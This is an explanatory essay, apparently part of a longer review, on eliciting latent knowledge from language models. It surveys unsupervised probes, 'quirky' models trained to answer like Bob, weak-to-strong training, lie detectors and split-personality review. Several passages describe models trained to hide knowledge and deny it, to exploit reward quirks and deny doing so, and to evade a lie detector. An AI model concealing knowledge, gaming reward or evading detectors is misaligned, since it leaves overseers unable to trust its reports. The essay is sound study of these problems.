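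People may also ask clear questions about the wrong things. Those who believe in miasma might ask whether the air in a hospital ward is clean, and the model could truthfully say yes while doctors carried germs from bed to bed on their hands. Asking whether the patients will recover would be safer, because people can recognise recovery without knowing what causes disease. Narrow elicitation is therefore most useful for questions about outcomes people already care about, and less useful for questions about causes they may have misunderstood. But some harms take decades to appear, so the answers have to cover a long enough period, or people in the future have to be able to judge in time.

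Restricting the questions also doesn't solve the problem of too many dictionaries. Christiano and colleagues allow questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which has a clear answer for anyone who knows about the theft. A reporter that has linked this question to what people will believe will still answer yes.

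## What experiments on language models show about truth and human opinion

Researchers can partly test whether a model's internal "true" state tracks the facts or people's beliefs. They look for a truth representation, an internal feature that differs between statements the model treats as true and as false. Such a feature might track what is true, what people believe or what earns the model a reward. These usually coincide, so an experiment can tell them apart only with statements on which they differ:

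| Statement | Is it true? | Do the relevant people believe it? | Would it earn a good rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats are mammals" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The exponent of matrix multiplication is 2", in 2025 | No | Many experts did | Probably |
| "Your essay is excellent", about a poor essay | No | Not most readers | Often, if the essay's author gives the rating |

Most early experiments used statements like the one about cats.

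### A probe that learns without answers

Researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, so the probe can learn people's mistakes along with the facts. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) replaces the labels with a rule of logic, that the probabilities of a statement and its denial should add up to 1. If a probe gives "Cats are mammals" a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial 0.1.

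They turned each question into two texts, one that answered yes and one that answered no, and recorded the model's internal activity for both. From each yes text they subtracted the average activity of all the yes texts, and they did the same for the no texts, so that the probe could not simply detect the word "yes". They then trained the probe to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

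where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two texts being true. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two answers of 0.5 cost 0.25, and a confident, consistent pair costs nothing.

Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten sets of questions, such as whether a film review was positive. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the questions. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time and the models' own answers 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the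 probe's did not fall at all. (Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have confused UnifiedQA more than the false answers did.)

So a model's internal activity can be a better guide to the right answer than its output. But people could answer all of these questions, so a feature that tracks human opinion would have predicted the answers as well as one that tracks truth. Burns guessed that the models of the time might represent only something close to what a person would call true.

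He also suggested a way to find a more capable model's own view. Such a model might have two logically consistent features, one for what people would say and one for what the model takes to be true. Researchers could use the unsupervised method to find both, then test them on questions too hard for any person. The feature for human opinion should give roughly even odds on these questions, because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own view should give confident predictions.

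This works only where people are aware that they don't know the answer. Many complexity theorists were confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2, so a feature representing their opinion would also have indicated confidence. People watching the vault after a well-hidden theft are just as sure that the diamond is still there.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy Burns's conditions perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with truth or belief. For example, a probe could give the yes text 1 and the no text 0 whenever a question has an even number of letters, and reverse them whenever the number is odd. Its answers would be consistent and confident, so its training loss would be zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but whether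 training will find them depends on which features stand out most in the network's activity.

To see what probes learn in training, Farquhar and colleagues used three models, the largest being the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In one experiment they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt about a film review. Many of the probes learned to detect which word had been added, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

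In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had assigned at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They may have found a feature for what somebody believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may instead have detected only whether two words matched, since "positive" or "negative" appeared once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer.

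Another experiment left Alice's opinion unstated. She sorted short texts by topic, and in the examples she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes trained by Burns's method gave the answer Alice would have given, and the others gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods usually gave the right answer, though the network's activity still separated companies from other topics, and the methods might have picked up that distinction.

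Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's suggestion that a model will have only a few truth-like features. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitious people and celebrities helps a model predict text from the internet. Anyone's beliefs are roughly consistent, so more consistency tests would not single out the model's own.

### Four standards for a belief

Probes that do learn from labelled statements have a different weakness, which the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found by testing them on negated statements. They tested a method that other researchers had used to train probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Its accuracy on common facts was above 80%, but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. A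 probe that had found the model's beliefs should have classified these accurately too.

This led Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, to propose four standards, which a feature can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the feature should be right about subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and ignore wording, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
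- Uniformity: researchers should be able to read it in the same way for cities, numbers and anything else.
- Use: the model should rely on it when working out what to write.

A feature that tracks what most people believe could do well on the first three criteria, which are accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a fair test of accuracy has to use settled facts, where a feature for "true and believed by most Westerners" gives the same answers as a feature for truth. A sensible person's opinions are also fairly coherent and cover many subjects.

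Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing what the model does. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation as a belief. But a model that predicts human writing would also use a feature for human opinion, so the test is more informative for a task that depends on the facts, such as choosing laboratory experiments.

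Existing models may not meet all four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements contained "not". Herrmann and Levinstein take this as weak evidence that models don't meet the uniformity standard, and accept that models may turn out to have nothing worth calling beliefs.

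### Models that answer like Bob

Researchers can also build a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the information to answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) further trained eight language models separately on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it named Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 41 = 74 true and 23 + 41 = 64 false.

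The main test copied the situation in the ELK report. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts, where people could check the labels, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's prompts. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe covered 89% of the distance.

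Probes on the middle layers of the network were the most reliable. On later layers, closer to the output, they sometimes switched to Bob's answers.

In Bob's prompts, training rewarded only his mistakes, so the experiment separates the right answer from the rewarded one. This is good evidence that a network can keep track of the right answer while giving a different one. But everybody except Bob believes that 23 + 41 is 64, so a probe that tracked ordinary human opinion would have done just as well.

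Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize the network's normal activity on Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of about 0.95. A detector like this might warn people that a model had reached an answer in an unusual way, but it would not show whether the answer was wrong.

### Weak teachers and easy questions

In 2023, Burns and other researchers at OpenAI tested whether a large model could become more accurate than the much smaller model that labelled its training data. They called this outcome weak-to-strong generalisation. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 after training on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2.

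The students still copied some errors. Discussing the 2023 results in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest that a student tends to correct a mistake if the right rule is simpler for it to learn than the teacher's version. Students recovered more of the right answers if they had first trained on unlabelled material about the same task, which may have made the right concept easier to find. But some mistakes also follow a simple rule. For example, a student can learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says, from raters who like being agreed with. The people who always mistake glass copies for diamonds make the same kind of simple, systematic error.

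Weak-to-strong experiments distinguish the truth from the teacher's labels. But the teacher is a small model that the student would not necessarily have learned about in training, whereas human writing contains a great deal about what people think. A model trained on that writing may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's.

Developers could instead train models only on questions that people can answer reliably. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reports that a model shown examples of third-grade problems did almost as well on college problems as one shown college examples. This is encouraging for the plan to train a reporter on simple scenes in the vault. But since people also know the answers to college problems, a human predictor could have done just as well.

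### Labels that fit together

By 2025 researchers could train whole models without human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label examples in whatever way made the labels fit together best. They gave each set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both labelled true, and α sets the balance between them. The search begins with about eight random labels. It then adds or changes one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score rises. Afterwards the model trains on the labels it has chosen.

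With Llama 3 models, this method worked as well as training on correct labels for two sets of questions. One set asked whether solutions to school maths problems were right. The other, TruthfulQA, contains common misconceptions, so it separates truth from popular belief, but not from expert belief, because its writers had to know the answers. The method also beat training on human labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The "right" reply there was defined as the one that most of four people preferred, so truth and human opinion could not differ.

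One of their tests used a question that models answer much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to say which the man had written. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers. Five human judges were right about 60% of the time. The model was right about 80% of the time, the same as when it learned from correct labels, and did worse when it learned from the judges' labels. It was therefore tracking something more accurate than the judges' opinions, though the judges were not experts and everyone involved already had the concepts of "man" and "woman".

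The method looks for a concept that makes the labels easy to predict from one another, which need not be truth, and it can find only concepts that are salient in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to like only poems that mentioned the sun and asking the model to find the better poem in each pair. The model did no better than chance. If a model contains knowledge that no person has, that knowledge might be as salient as the writers' gender or as hard to find as the preference for the sun.

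Finally, they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average it scored about the same as a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from the system Anthropic used to rate Claude 4 Opus in training, so they measure what would earn reward and only indirectly what is true.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argued that the questions in earlier studies were unusually favorable because truth was the feature that stood out most, about half of the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They built question sets without these advantages and used Llama 3.1 models to test several methods, including one that is similar to Wen's but takes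 less compute.

One set contained comments by politicians and other public figures, each accurate or inaccurate and left-leaning or right-leaning. The prompt asked about accuracy, but most methods sorted the comments by political leaning. In another set, the methods had to spot malicious computer commands after seeing examples of which 99% or even 100% were safe, and the unsupervised ones did poorly. A third set mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no agreed answer. Many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and one marked every typically liberal opinion as correct.

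The results on political comments are the most relevant to the difference between truth and belief. Political outlook, which groups of people share, stood out more than accuracy did, even though the models were answering questions that people can check. Combining several probes, or mixing unsupervised training with labelled easy questions, helped on some tests but not reliably.

### Secrets and lies

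A model that conceals what it knows is a harder test than one that repeats Bob's mistakes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model wrote replies that made sense only if the user was a woman, but said it did not know the user's gender. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which required no access to the model's internals.

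*MechELK* (2026) describes a method that examines the network itself. The method finds parts of the network that seem to carry knowledge, checks whether changing them has the expected effects, and then strengthens them. It found hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

How well such methods work depends heavily on why the model says something false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) compared four lie detectors. On 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters that were only prompted to lie, all four detectors worked better as the models became more capable. On 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, every detector that relied on the network's internal activity or on the probabilities of its words became much less accurate. A detector that read the model's written reasoning was still right about 82% of the time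 when lies and honest answers counted equally, partly because Cooney had chosen the beliefs by using the written reasoning to confirm that the models held them.

Models can also learn to evade a particular detector. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade the paper's method of reading hidden knowledge, and recommends using the method alongside other checks.

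Some researchers train a second model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions in ordinary language about the network's activity. Like the reporter in the ELK problem, the oracle may learn to give explanations that its trainers would find convincing, whether or not they are true.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that stay off until the model has replied, then come on so that it reviews its own reply as an "honest persona". They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in how it earned reward, and to deny doing so. One quirk was a preference for replies that mention the populations of countries.

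| Reviewer | Replies that exploited a quirk and that it caught | Clean replies that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, which had never learned the quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona was trained on reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it might have been predicting Claude's objections. That can't be the whole explanation, because the persona often named the invented quirks, which the reviews did not mention. In this case the method separated what earned the model reward from the model's own account of it. However, in the most accurate version, the extra weights were also on while the model reread its reply, which changed the activity they were meant to examine. That version had an overall accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, when the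 activity was left unchanged.

### What the grader wants

Researchers can change what earns reward and watch what the model does, instead of looking inside the network. Harris and colleagues do this by describing the evaluator in each training prompt, including how reliable she is. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters judged people's answers to one-digit addition problems. When an answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for marking it wrong and s points for agreeing with it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If s was spread evenly over that range, both responses earned 1 point on average, so a model without information about s gained nothing by correcting wrong answers. A model given a description of the evaluator could learn that corrections earned more points whenever s was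 below 1.

The researchers then described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. These are averages over nine training runs, three of which did not produce the effect.

In a second experiment, they trained a Llama model on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased articles. It was even-handed on 64.8% of the test topics, compared with 49.8% without the labels. The original model, which had never trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed on 82.0%, so the labels prevented only some of the bias caused by the training.

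A model trained like this learns to give the answer each evaluator wants. If the description specifies a perfect evaluator and the model can do the sum, it gives the right answer. But if the model can't predict how a perfect evaluator would judge a difficult case, it may instead give the answer a very careful person would. It would then have the same weakness as the ideal onlooker in the ELK report, who misses any tampering that relies on an effect nobody knows about.

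Harris and colleagues measured only what their models wrote, so a model that accepted a wrong sum may still have represented the right one internally.

### Why the experimenters need the answers

Researchers score all the methods for recovering truth against answers that somebody already knows. Mallen and colleagues say that experiments on questions that human experts cannot answer would be impractical, because researchers would have nothing to measure progress against. Even unsupervised methods use some known answers. Burns's method finds a line with true statements at one end and false ones at the other, but does not identify which end is which, so the researchers chose the labelling that gave the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer of the network to probe by checking where Burns's method worked best on ordinary maths problems.

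Lie detectors have the same difficulty. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a collection of replies in which a false answer counts as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gets the statement right without that instruction. The collection therefore cannot include a lie about something that only the model knows.

Researchers imitate an AI system that knows more than its human teachers by training a model with a less reliable teacher. This teacher may be a smaller model, five people guessing bloggers' gender, or a character named Bob whose answers contain errors. The researchers hide the correct answers during training, then use them to grade the results. This is a reasonable way to study the effects of a teacher's mistakes, but a poor way to study a model that knows something no human does, because people already know the hidden answers and the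 model has probably read them or something similar.

Probes may also find the right answer more easily when an error was planted than when the model acquired it naturally. Mallen and colleagues usually taught Bob's mistakes by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. Their best probe covered 76% of the distance to the right answer in those models, compared with 69% when they retrained the whole network. The right answer might be even harder to find in a model that had learned to mimic human error throughout its training.

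Good scores on questions with known answers can therefore hide a failure. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues' shorter account of their study, gives the example of a monitor meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. Nobody could test the monitor on the real cases in advance, and people might not discover its faults until it failed catastrophically.

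### Models that know more than every expert

Some of these results should hold however much a model knows. Farquhar's proof, like the theorems of Friedl and colleagues, does not depend on the model's ability, because an irrelevant property of the questions can satisfy Burns's conditions in any network. The results of the experiments with Alice probably also apply to more capable models. Such models are likely to be better at representing what various people think, so a search for consistent opinions could go wrong in more ways. One model that learned to evade a probe is enough to show that passing a probe does not prove honesty.

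The positive results are less certain to carry over to more capable models. The middle layers of the quirky models kept the right answer even when the output was wrong, and more capable models may plausibly do the same, because a system needs accurate information to plan or predict well. But the probes in that experiment learned from statements that people had written and could judge. A model that discovers something new may not connect it to the human sentence that describes it, and a probe trained on human sentences might then miss it. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess concepts without any connection to language.

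The results on bloggers' gender seem likely to carry over to other cases where a model knows more because it has seen more data. A medical model that predicts arthritis from millions of records is a similar case, because arthritis is a familiar concept and doctors can later check whether the patient develops it. None of these studies tested a probe on knowledge that requires a new concept, or on a question where all the experts were confident and wrong.

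Recent mathematics could supply such questions. An OpenAI model found the new bound on matrix multiplication. Suppose researchers had probed the model after it had the proof but before anyone had read it. If a feature marked "the exponent is 2" as false, it almost certainly would not have been tracking what complexity theorists believed. The feature could classify a single statement correctly by luck, so researchers would need to test many, and they would have to choose the feature using older statements whose answers they already knew. If the model had been trained with rewards from a proof checker, the test could not distinguish a feature for truth from one for what the checker accepts.
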